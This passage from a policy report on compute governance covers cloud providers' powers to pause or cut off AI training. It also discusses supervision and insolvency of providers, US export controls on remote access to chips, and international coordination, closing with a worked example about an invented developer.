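Neither the EU nor the United States has a system for cutting off a developer's compute. The AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to withdraw a model, but gives it no equivalent power over the company that supplies the compute. The American cloud proposal of 2024 would not have allowed a training run to be halted just because the finished model might be dangerous. Heim and colleagues conclude that the US government would need new legal powers, formal rules on when a developer may have compute on a given scale, and an agreed channel between regulators and providers.

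The more harm a response would do if it were a mistake, the more evidence it should require. Heim and colleagues list many possible responses but don't say what evidence each one needs. The table shows one way to set those requirements.

| Response | Evidence | Who decides | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the customer to explain | Measured use doesn't match the declared use | Provider | A few hours of staff time |
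| Check the records | A suspicious report, or random selection | Provider or authority | Staff time, and some confidential information revealed |
| Refuse more chips | No proof that the customer gave a required notice | Provider, under a fixed rule | A delayed project |
| Slow or pause the work | Strong evidence of an unapproved run or continuing harm | Authority, or the provider in an emergency | Lost computing time |
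| Close the account | A serious violation, confirmed after the customer has replied | Authority, subject to appeal | Everything the customer runs there stops |

Workload classification can justify the first response but not a pause. A missing notice is much easier to establish, since the customer either has the authority's receipt or doesn't. Rules that depend on documents are therefore easier to enforce than rules that depend on interpreting power-meter readings.

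Pausing a training run costs money but does little lasting damage, because the developer can restart from the latest checkpoint. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a pause on 40,000 chips would waste about $1.9 million a day. For a run that costs over $100 million, a regulator could reasonably accept a two-day pause while it examined good evidence of a violation. Pausing inference, by contrast, immediately cuts users off from the service.

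Heim and colleagues also include fines among a provider's possible responses. A private company can charge a penalty only if the contract allows it, so fines are better left to the authority.

### Stopping one particular model

If a developer runs ten models on 30,000 rented chips and one model starts spreading from computer to computer, the provider can switch off all the chips, but it doesn't know which ones hold that model. Heim and colleagues rated closing an account as "highly feasible" in 2024. They thought stopping a single model was impossible unless the provider could see the customer's code or data, though further technical work might change that.

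On platforms where the provider hosts the model itself, such as Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, it can withdraw one model and leave the others running, because it has to know which model handles each request. Heim and colleagues mostly left such services out of their analysis, which concerned customers who rent machines and choose their own software.

The problem remains for those customers. Guo and Tomlinson recommend confidential computing, which improves security but lets the provider see even less. In principle, the same technology could let a chip check a model's digital fingerprint and block it from running. The SL5 draft already calls for chips that run only signed programs. But Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host computer's processor for important parts of this protection.

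Even with better chips, a list of banned models would be trivial to evade, because changing a single parameter completely changes a model's fingerprint. A list of permitted models would be much harder to evade, but someone would have to approve every new version, including each small adjustment a developer makes during research. That amounts to licensing models and would need a political decision as well as a technical one.

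A cheaper measure would be to require large customers to run each covered model under its own sub-account. The provider could then stop the model by closing the sub-account. A dishonest customer could load the model elsewhere, but sub-accounts would save time if an honest developer had lost control of a model. The authority should still order the developer to withdraw the model first, since the developer knows where all the copies are, and keep closure of the whole account in reserve.

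### Wrongful cut-offs and essential services

Internet Policy Review's *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?*, an opinion piece from November 2026, points out that an organisation using an AI service often contracts with a supplier several steps away from the data centre's owner. A hospital may therefore never have heard of the provider whose machines it depends on. AI tools that help radiologists read chest X-rays are available in around half of the NHS trusts in England. In a survey announced in October, 86% of British financial firms reported using AI, for fraud detection among other things. These figures don't show how many hospitals or banks would struggle without AI, and some of the tools may run on the organisation's own computers. But an authority that closed a large developer's account could easily interrupt services that had nothing to do with the violation.

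Heim and colleagues call for a process of appeal and correction without describing one. A workable version could include:

- written notice with reasons, before the cut-off if possible and within a day if not
- a review within days by someone independent of both the provider and the official who made the decision
- preservation of the customer's data and weights until the appeal is over
- permission to keep essential services running while training stops.

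The last safeguard requires the authority to know in advance which essential services depend on which customers. European financial regulators have registers of banks' technology contracts that would help, but the laws discussed earlier provide no equivalent for hospitals. Moving to another provider also takes time, since a replacement may need testing before doctors can rely on it. Even if a hospital can export its data, it may lose what the proprietary model could do with them.

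If liability rules fine a provider for serving a bad customer but it pays nothing for wrongly cutting off a good one, it will close small accounts too readily. It will still hesitate to cut off its largest customers because they bring in so much money. A law could protect a provider from liability when it follows an official order in good faith, but leave it liable for cut-offs it makes on its own initiative. Emergency cut-offs would need an exception, with a short deadline for the authority to confirm or reverse them.

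### What providers could have seen of the autumn cyberattacks

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about attackers who use AI agents. The agency had seen a marked rise in such attacks since September. The attackers combine software originally made for testing an organisation's defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Illegal resellers sell access to a company's model without permission. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the attacks affect organisations across many sectors. One tool, Artex, was reportedly behind an October break-in at the European Commission.

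What a provider could have done depends on how the attacker obtained the model.

| How the attacker gets the model | Who could notice | What they could see | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs an open model on its own computer | No provider | Nothing | Nothing |
| Rents a few chips to run an open model | The compute provider | A small rental, payment details, network traffic | The account |
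| Uses an open model on a hosted service | The host | The requests themselves | The account, or the model for everyone |
| Buys access through an illegal reseller | The company that serves the model | Requests from many unrelated users through one account | The reseller's account |

An attacker who rents chips would be hard to spot from usage data, because running an open model for an attack looks much like running it for a small business. But the NCSC found that these attack tools make a lot of noise on a network, so they are easy to detect for now. If the attack software runs on the rented machine, the provider could notice it probing thousands of addresses, or a victim could report where the traffic came from. The provider could then close the account without knowing which model was involved. If only the model runs there and the attack software runs elsewhere, the provider sees only requests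 and answers, which it may not be able to read.

When a reseller is involved, the company that serves the model can see the most, because it handles the text of the requests. A cloud company that only supplies the machines would see one customer, the developer, and could hardly close a frontier developer's account because of a few criminals among its users. The duty to investigate should therefore fall on whoever deals with the user directly. Identity checks would make it harder for a reseller to return under another name, but a reseller with stolen or borrowed identities could still do so.

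An authority would need to know what share of attacks uses each of these routes before deciding where to focus. It should also treat the finding about noise with some caution, because the NCSC can count only attacks that somebody noticed, and it warns that future tools may be built for stealth.

Uren (2026) argues that it is too late to keep strong hacking abilities away from criminals because open-weight models have closed the gap with frontier ones. The NCSC mainly recommends that potential victims improve their own security, since basic measures would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen. Cutting off accounts can make attacks more expensive and help investigators find the attackers, but it is a poor substitute for fixing the weaknesses they exploit.

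### Who supervises the providers

Heim and colleagues warn that a provider and a developer with close ties have unusually strong incentives to agree on a false report, because both profit from rapid progress. The warning applies to companies such as Google that supply computing power to their own laboratories, and also to Microsoft and Amazon, which have close financial ties with OpenAI and Anthropic respectively.

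Rivalry can distort a provider's decisions too. Anthropic is both a customer and a competitor of SpaceX. If SpaceX had a legal duty to inspect and halt suspicious training runs, it could delay Anthropic's models or learn about its plans. Staff who see customers' usage data should therefore be separate from the provider's own AI team, and an authority should approve any decision to cut off a competitor. Heim and colleagues suggest rules to keep providers and customers independent, protection for whistleblowers and, in the strongest cases, limits on partnerships between providers and customers.

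| Method | What the authority gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A list of providers, sites and capacity | Relies on companies to come forward and tell the truth |
| Licensing | Conditions for selling frontier-scale compute, and a way to punish breaches | Closing a large provider would hurt all its customers |
| Outside audit | Regular checks by specialists | The provider usually pays the auditor, and there is no settled AI standard to audit against |
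| Inspection | First-hand evidence, including from surprise visits | Requires expert public staff |

Registration is the obvious first step because it costs little and the other methods need a list of companies. Heim and colleagues propose backing it with spot checks and a register of chip sales, which could reveal that a provider had bought far more hardware than it declared.

Inspection is more practical here than in most industries. The five hyperscalers, the six leading neoclouds and SpaceX total only twelve companies. A team of inspectors that spent three weeks on each could visit all of them in 36 weeks, although it would see only a sample of their sites. It could compare customer records with bills, review how the provider handled a few recent warnings, and check whether anyone had overruled the staff responsible. A provider with a conflict of interest is most likely to mislead a regulator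 about these matters.

Outside auditors could do more of the routine work once NIST finishes its standards. Many American cloud companies that handle arms data already choose auditors certified under a federal security programme, although the law doesn't require a formal certificate. If the authority chose the auditor and received the full report, it would matter less that the provider pays the auditor.

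A licence adds the power to stop a provider from operating, but a regulator would rarely be willing to close Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. It needs a smaller sanction, such as a ban on accepting new frontier-scale customers, which would leave existing services running. Heim and colleagues also suggest making access to the latest chips depend on compliance. Licensing makes most sense for the few companies that can supply the computing power for a frontier training run. Extending it to every small cloud company would add cost and help the incumbents.

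### When a provider runs out of money

A well-supervised provider can still go bankrupt. Data centres often belong to separate companies that borrow heavily and repay the debt from a technology company's rent. One such company issued $27.3 billion of debt, due in 2049, for Meta's large site in Louisiana. Meta agreed to make a capped payment in some circumstances if its leases end and the property has lost value. These terms protect the investors, but they don't establish whether a service running there could continue. The Bank of England has warned that data centres unable to support newer chips could become outdated sooner than expected, leaving less cash to repay lenders.

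Two earlier failures went fairly smoothly because someone provided funding in time. In October 2022 a court ordered the liquidation of UKCloud, which served British public bodies. The Cabinet Office provided £20 million in working capital and agreed to cover some of the official liquidator's costs. By February 2023 the customers had moved elsewhere, reportedly without unexpected disruption. Cyxtera, an American data centre operator, entered court-supervised restructuring in June 2023. Its existing lenders committed up to $200 million, subject to court approval, and the company reported that it kept operating normally.

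Neither company was supporting a frontier developer of today's size. If Nscale failed, for example, Anthropic could need much longer to replace the capacity than the four months UKCloud's customers had. Internet Policy Review uses the term "continuity-funding gap" for the difference between the money needed to keep, move or safely close a service and the money that can lawfully reach it in time. The EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to help customers switch, and DORA requires financial firms to have tested exit plans, but a right to switch doesn't fund the service's electricity while customers move.

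A licence could require large providers to set aside money for an orderly closure. If a provider cost $1.2 billion a year to run, a four-month reserve would be $400 million. That is a heavy burden for a young company, so a regulator might instead accept a bank guarantee or a commitment from the provider's largest customers to pay for the transition.

Bankruptcy also threatens security. A failing provider may hold its customers' model weights and the records of who used its machines while its guards and engineers are looking for other jobs. The law should require whoever takes over the company to keep the weights and records secure, preserve the records for investigators, and erase the weights before selling the hardware. The authority should also approve the buyer of any frontier-scale site, because a bankruptcy sale could otherwise give a hostile owner access that it could not get by breaking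 in.

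## Reaching data centres in other countries

Inspectors can normally enter data centres only in their own country, but customers can rent chips almost anywhere. The United States has tried to extend its authority to foreign data centres through export controls, which can apply abroad because most advanced AI chips depend on American technology. Since 19 November 2026, these controls have also covered foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. They are meant to keep that power from military rivals and are not designed to assess whether AI models are safe.

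### Why renting needed no licence

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The bureau amended the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A company needs a licence from the bureau to send a covered chip to a restricted destination. The controls also apply when someone moves a chip from one foreign country to another, or changes its user or use within the same country. They cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a chip that TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan remains subject to American law after a Malaysian company buys it.

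The export controls restricted shipments of chips according to who would own them. Sending H100s to a Chinese company's own data centre in Malaysia required a licence, because the company had its headquarters in China. But a Malaysian company that owned the data centre could generally buy the chips and rent the same Chinese company access to them over the internet.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a January 2009 opinion in which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that providing computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to the export rules, a view it confirmed in 2014. The customer receives only the results of a calculation, and the hardware stays where it is. For AI, however, the result can be a finished model, which may be worth far more to the customer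 than the chips.

In 2025 the bureau narrowed the gap slightly. It warned companies that they might need a licence to give Chinese customers access to advanced chips for training AI models, according to Baker McKenzie (2026), another law firm. The warning relied on older controls on military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction, so the need for a licence depended on what the customer might do with the model. The warning set no general limit on how much computing power a Chinese company could rent.

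### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried a much broader approach in its last days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published on 15 January 2025, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for destinations and companies the government trusted. It also updated a scheme for approving foreign data centres in advance and put a new export control on the weights of some of the most advanced closed models.

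For many countries the rule set a quota in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip performance in US export rules. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, but each number is half as long, so its total processing performance (TPP) stays the same. Using TPP therefore avoids one ambiguity in counting FLOP. The standard quota per country was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

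The rule would have given American officials a much better view of where large clusters were being built. But SIA (2025), the American chip industry's association, called it "poorly calibrated" and objected that it covered ordinary computing products regardless of how many a customer bought or how the customer used them. That criticism was fair if the aim was to find frontier training runs, since a company could need a licence without having a cluster close to frontier scale. A rule against smuggling, however, has to cover smaller shipments, because a smuggler can combine them.

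The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally remove it for another eighteen months. A copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, last checked for updates in August 2026, still included instructions for applicants on calculating TPP for countries with a quota. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes uncertainty during this period about which parts of the old rule still applied.

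### The January 2026 rule on sales to China

In January 2026 the US government made it easier to sell some chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. Nvidia's H200, at about 15,800 TPP, is below that limit, while its newer B200, at about 36,000, is well above it.

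A seller must meet several conditions set out in the Federal Register. Its total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of its shipments of that product to US customers. The recipient must also run "rigorous" know-your-customer checks to stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

That condition covered cases in which a buyer keeps the chips but lets others use their computing power. But it made the recipient responsible for the checks, and American officials can't readily inspect the records of a data centre in Shanghai. It also applied only to chips sold under these licences, so it didn't affect a Chinese company that rented H200s from a Malaysian provider.

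### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered a bill to regulate rentals directly. Representative Bill Huizenga argued in the House debate that a customer barred from buying a chip should be barred from renting one too. The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as printed in the Congressional Record, would add "remote access" to the activities that the government can regulate under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The term covers a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

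The bill would give Commerce a power without specifying how to use it. It doesn't set a threshold or require any provider to check its customers. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations but would not need their approval. FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) that closing the gap requires cloud providers to check their customers. Commerce would have to add that requirement by regulation.

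Representative Michael Baumgartner told the House that the bill could help prevent, among other things, the use of American chips to train models for automated cyberattacks or "systems that evade human oversight." These concerns are closer to AI safety than most of the debate over export controls. But the power would cover only foreign persons, so Commerce could not use it to examine the same work by an American developer.

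The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to a release from its sponsor on Capitol Releases. Congress Docket's *H.R. 2683 Remote Access Security Act* shows it reaching the Senate the next day. The Senate already had a matching bill. Baker McKenzie thought the Senate might pass the measure by unanimous consent, a faster procedure used when no senator objects. The bill had not become law when FDD Action endorsed it in late June.

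The annual defence bill has since carried other chip measures forward. The Office of Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026) reported in July that the Senate's version was expected to include the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, which concern sales of advanced chips to China, chipmaking equipment and smuggling. All three are in the negotiated text released on 8 December, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act is not among them. Unless it passes some other way before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

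### The November 2026 rule, step by step

The administration acted without waiting for Congress, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which applies immediately while the public comments on it. The rule regulates the export, reexport or transfer of the chips that a data centre uses to provide the rental service, rather than the service itself.

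Suppose a Malaysian company orders 5,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese software group, which wants to train a language model.

1. **The destination.** Malaysia is one of five countries to which advanced chips now need a licence, along with Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The exporter therefore needs one for all 5,000 chips, whoever will use them.
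2. **The customer's headquarters.** The subsidiary is in Singapore, but its ultimate parent is in China. The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under American arms embargoes that includes China, Iran and North Korea.
3. **The amount.** The 1,000 chips come to 15.8 million TPP. This is above the threshold of 12 million, so the planned rental requires a licence too.
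4. **The decision.** Officials review the application for the rental case by case. They can refuse it, and the rule does not promise approval to a customer with a harmless project.

If the Malaysian company had an American parent, the first requirement would not apply, provided that the exporter reported on the shipments. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption concerns the destination, so the separate limit on rentals to Chinese customers would still apply.

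The second licence depends on whether the company supplying the chips has "knowledge" of how the data centre will use them. Under US export law, knowledge includes awareness that a use is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge if a company deliberately avoids finding out. An exporter that knows a data centre's main customer is Chinese can't protect itself by not asking how many chips the customer will rent. Under the rule, exporters and data centres are also expected to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

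**Linked data centres.** Splitting the 1,000 chips between two buildings would not necessarily avoid the threshold. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds up the TPP across sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, so two sites with 500 chips each could count as one. Ten sites with 700 chips each might not count together if they were on separate networks and perhaps had different owners, even though the customer would have 7,000 chips. Such an arrangement would be awkward for training one large model but would work well for experiments or for running finished models. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

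**Later changes of use.** If the data centre started with a French customer and replaced it with a Chinese one a year later, its owner or operator would then need a licence, even if it had taken no part in the original export. This is essential because chips stay in use for years and customers can change much more often. The rule also drops the usual allowance for foreign products with only a small share of American content, so putting the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the licence requirement.

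Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions." This threat is severe for a provider that wants to keep expanding, but less so for one that already has all the chips it needs.

The limit on rentals does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses products for an online shop or videos for a social network. The bureau considers these less of a threat to national security. Without the exception, the rule would have restricted a large amount of ordinary business. But the same chips can switch from recommending videos to training a language model within a day, so someone has to check that the customer keeps to the declared use. Gargiulo and Kulp's power measurements, described earlier, compared language models with non-AI tasks, so they don't establish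 that a provider could tell a recommender from a language model.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

At 15,800 TPP each, about 760 H100s reach the threshold. A provider using B200s would reach it with about 330. Such a cluster is far too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Running for 90 days at 34% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would perform:

760 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.34 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP

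This amount of training compute is a fifth of the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk and a fiftieth of California's threshold for frontier models. Training GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 470 times as much. The Biden administration's proposed reporting duty for large clusters would have started at about 100,000 H100s, roughly 130 times the size of this cluster.

The low threshold makes more sense for running models than for training them. If one copy of an advanced open-weight model needs 36 chips, 760 chips could run 21 copies. A military intelligence agency could do a lot with those copies without training any models. The low threshold also leaves a safety margin as algorithms need less computing power each year.

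But TPP measures only speed, so a customer renting 700 H100s at one site would stay below the threshold however long it kept them. After about 16 months, it could have used more than 10^25 FLOP. Few developers would want to wait that long for one model, though they might use the chips to train a series of smaller ones.

The table compares the rule with the safety thresholds in six hypothetical cases. The last column assumes that the customer uses every chip for 90 days at 34% of its peak speed.

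| Customer and machines | Is a licence required for the remote access? | Compute in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to train a language model | Yes | 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| The same company rents 700 at a single, unlinked site | No, below the threshold | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| A Chinese online shop rents 5,000 for product recommendations | No, exempt | 1.3 × 10^25 |
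| A Chinese company rents 1,000 in Virginia | Apparently not, because nobody exports the chips | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| A French start-up rents 40,000 in Norway | No | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| OpenAI rents 100,000 in Norway | No | 2.6 × 10^26 |

The last two customers could train models that fall under safety laws in Europe or California, but this rule would not require their provider to tell anyone about the work. The first customer would need a licence for a model well below the usual safety thresholds, and the licence would not show that the model was safe. An official might ask what the model was for, but the application concerns the risk to American security and foreign policy. The rule requires no safety test, incident report or access to the finished model.

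The Virginia case shows another limit of the rule, which applies to exports, reexports and transfers in foreign countries. A chip that stays in the United States generally undergoes none of these, so the 2009 view of cloud services appears to still hold for American data centres. The Remote Access Security Act could close that part of the gap, because its definition covers a foreign person using the chip from elsewhere, even if the chip never leaves the country. Commerce's proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers would also have covered this use.

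*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the new limits as applying to data centres in arms-embargoed countries, but the rule itself covers data centres anywhere that serve companies from those countries. An operator in Spain with a large Chinese customer therefore has to take the rule into account.

### Disputes over legality, enforcement and cost

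The bill's supporters have given the rule's opponents an argument. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator McCormick, 2025) stated that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address remote access". FDD Action went further in June 2026, saying that the bureau had no authority to require a licence when Chinese companies trained models on rented chips. A company could argue that the bureau still lacked that authority in November.

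The government can reply that the rule concerns hardware, which the 2018 Act clearly lets it control. This is a strong argument for a new shipment, since the exporter needs permission to send the chips and officials may consider how the recipient will use them. It is weaker when the chips stay where they are and the data centre signs a contract with a new customer. The export regulations already treat a change of end use or end user in a foreign country as a transfer, so the government has a legal basis for requiring a licence. A company could still argue that renting out computing time doesn't change the end user for the purposes of the regulations, especially since the bureau had said for years that cloud computing was outside its rules.

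Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable" claims about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that Chinese companies used remotely. Companies that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions could now face questions about what they did before November. If the government clearly promised not to penalise past conduct that followed the published opinions, providers would be more willing to disclose their existing customers. The promise could exclude military use and deliberate concealment.

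Commerce issued the rule without first asking for comments, citing the 2018 Act, which exempts export controls from much of the normal rulemaking process. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment. The courts may never settle the legal questions, because the Act also limits court review and exporters that need licences have good reason not to sue the office that grants them.

The rule's authorship is also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The bureau has to interpret and enforce technical terms that other officials drafted, such as "linked data centres," though this doesn't make the rule invalid.

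Enforcement depends on information that is mostly abroad. To find a violation, the bureau has to connect a shipment of chips to a data centre, the data centre to a customer, the customer to its ultimate parent, and the parent to an amount of computing power. Licence applications and the reports on American companies' shipments will help with the first link. The others require customer contracts and usage records, which a provider that wants to hide a Chinese customer will not volunteer. Chip location checks can help confirm that the hardware is in the declared country, but they can't identify who is using it from elsewhere.

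Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticises the rule for giving no country-by-country evidence for choosing these five, and for not establishing how much new licences would achieve beyond better enforcement of the old controls. The outlet is little known, but readers can check both objections against what the government publishes. The number of licences refused would be a poor measure of success. Better measures would be how many unlicensed rentals investigators found, how large they were, and whether the customers lost access or changed provider.

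The controversy over Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows why the bureau is worried. Officials are investigating whether the company broke chip export controls. Johnson cites reports that its deals with Nvidia were worth $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Nobody has established this, and the rule doesn't mention the company. If the suspicion is correct, the government had trouble tracking physical chips under the old rules, and tracking computing time will be harder.

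A Chinese group could also evade the headquarters test by moving its headquarters to Singapore on paper while the same people continued to run it. The bureau wants companies to look into Chinese ownership and control, but including control in the test itself would be clearer. The rule covers indirect rentals in principle, but a data centre cannot count the chips used by a reseller's customers if the reseller refuses to name those customers.

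The cost of compliance is small for a single large customer but harder to estimate for the industry. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, renting 760 H100s costs about $13 million a year, so a $100,000 investigation of the customer's ownership would add less than 1%. But a provider also has to find out which of its smaller customers are Chinese and whether any are buying through intermediaries. CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) warned that the bill could seriously disrupt cloud companies' compliance work, because they had assumed for nearly twenty years that selling computing power was not an export. The November rule overturns part of that assumption for foreign data centres.

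The destination licences burden even providers with no Chinese customers. A Brazilian cloud company must wait for a licence, while an American company building a data centre nearby is exempt if the required reports are submitted. The exemption may be justified if American companies are less likely to pass chips on, but it also gives them a commercial advantage. A Brazilian company with good records should be able to earn the same treatment, for instance by accepting regular inspections.

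### Where the computing power is

The United States has more influence over AI computing than any other country, partly because so much of it is there. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its data set and China 15%. The data set covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025, and secrecy makes Chinese systems harder to count. Liang's July 2026 article on very large data centres also puts the United States far ahead. These figures are good evidence of a large American lead but not of the exact shares today.

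American companies also own much of the hardware in other countries. The five hyperscalers, which own most of the world's AI computing power, run data centres on several continents. A data centre in Singapore may have an American operator, a Chinese customer and chips from Taiwan, and each gives a different government a reason to take an interest.

Legislators have tried to deal with this by attaching rules to different parts of the business.

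| What the rule depends on | Example | Who can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the machines are | The EU's energy reporting for data centres | A European developer that rents machines abroad |
| Where the provider is based | The American proposal of 2024 for cloud companies | A customer of a foreign provider |
| Where the chip or its technology comes from | The American rule of November 2026 | A user of chips made without American technology |
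| Where the finished model is on sale | The EU's AI Act | A developer that keeps its model off the European market |

The American approach has the longest reach because almost every leading AI chip depends on American designs, software or manufacturing technology. But it gives the government more power over who gets chips than over what people do with them afterwards. A host country has more power over how chips are used within its borders than over who gets them. Malaysian officials, for example, can enter a data centre in Malaysia, seize its records and question its staff, but they can't stop Nvidia from supplying a data centre elsewhere. American and Malaysian officials could oversee a Malaysian data centre much better together than either could alone.

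### When business moves

A company can train a model on a cluster far from its users, sending the data there and downloading the weights when training ends, so cheap electricity, available chips and fast construction matter more than distance. A country with stricter checks could therefore lose customers to a country with looser ones, as Egan and Heim warned. The new host would gain jobs and tax revenue, and the first country could no longer monitor the work.

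The two halves of the November rule would apply differently to such moves. A Chinese customer that gives up 1,000 H100s in Malaysia and rents the same number in Vietnam gains nothing under the limit on rentals, because that limit applies everywhere outside the United States. An ordinary data centre company that doesn't want to wait for a licence can benefit from building in a country not on the list of five. The government can add countries to the list, but often only after construction has begun. It also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or worse treatment under the export rules.

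Moving to another country is much harder for developers at frontier scale. A developer that needs 100,000 of the latest chips must find a site with hundreds of megawatts of power and a supplier willing to send the hardware. Few places can offer these quickly, and a country that abolished all oversight to attract developers would still depend on a handful of foreign companies for chips. The risk of losing business is therefore a better argument against heavy obligations on clusters of several hundred chips than against requiring a brief notification for clusters of 100,000.

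Excluded customers may also turn to Chinese chips. According to Techkoll, Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang has argued that China should be able to buy earlier generations of American technology so that it remains dependent on American infrastructure. Nvidia makes money from such sales, but the argument is worth considering, because the United States can identify and cut off customers who rely on American chips but not those with a complete Chinese supply chain. The argument depends on whether access would slow the development of Chinese alternatives. If China would build them just as fast anyway, selling it more chips would add to its computing power without giving the United States any lasting influence.

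### What governments could agree on

Scholars' proposals range from shared rules for customer checks to a worldwide limit on AI training. In one of the more modest proposals, Egan and Heim suggest a body for compute providers modelled on the one that sets standards against money laundering. Governments would agree on which customers providers must check and what they must record, and each country would enforce the standard at home. The agreement could begin with a few countries, provided they included the main data centre hosts and chip suppliers.

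*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify whole jurisdictions rather than individual companies. Certified countries could put pressure on a country that stays out by refusing imports of goods whose production involved its AI and by no longer sending it specialised hardware. This would weaken the incentive to attract developers through lax rules, because a country that did so might lose access to both chips and export markets.

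The hardware part of the threat is easier to carry out than the import ban. A customs officer can identify a shipment of AI chips but would struggle to tell whether somebody designed a car part with help from an uncertified model. Certification would also have to depend on what a country's inspectors do, not only on what its laws require, because governments could otherwise pass the required laws and never enforce them.

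*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* goes further by proposing a "pause button" that would let authorities restrict training around the world. It combines limits built into chips with hardware tracking, licences and production caps. Much of this would need chips that manufacturers have not yet made. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and verify where chips are and how people use them. The treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, which the full output of 760 H100s would reach in about 45 days, so enforcing the ban would mean watching clusters about as small as those in the November rule.

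American export controls are meant to preserve the United States' lead over China, whereas under such a treaty both countries would accept the same limits and some form of verification. American officials could use the same records for both purposes, but the Chinese government would have little reason to supply them if it expected them to help exclude its companies. A separate inspection body, with strict limits on how governments may use its findings, would make participation more plausible, although the two countries would still be rivals.

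Countries can start with a narrower problem. The developer in the earlier example, which splits a run of 10^26 FLOP among three providers, could choose providers in three different countries. To notice this, the three authorities would need:

- the same method for calculating how much computing power a customer has used
- a reliable way to recognise the same ultimate owner under different company names
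- legal permission to exchange the figures, and a duty to keep them confidential
- an agreement on which authority contacts the developer.

Bank supervisors deal with a similar problem through supervisory colleges, in which the authorities responsible for one international bank meet and share information, usually led by its home supervisor. Governments could set up a college for each of the largest compute providers. The home authority would examine the company's central records, and the host authorities would inspect the local sites. This would not require a universal treaty, because a college could begin with the countries where the provider has most of its machines.

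Host countries have reasons to insist on being full members. If a Malaysian data centre sends customer information only to the US government, Malaysian authorities may learn nothing about a dangerous model running in their country. They may also worry that American officials will use the information to help American companies. An agreement could require the data centre to report to Malaysia first and allow Malaysia to pass on only what the other authorities need. In return, the United States could license chips faster for operators that accept joint inspections.

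## Comparing the proposals on one case

Larkfield is an invented company. It is based in California, has 60 employees and little revenue, and few people in the industry have heard of it. It rents 40,000 H100s from an American provider for 90 days and trains a language model on them. At 34% of the chips' peak speed, the run comes to:

40,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.34 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP

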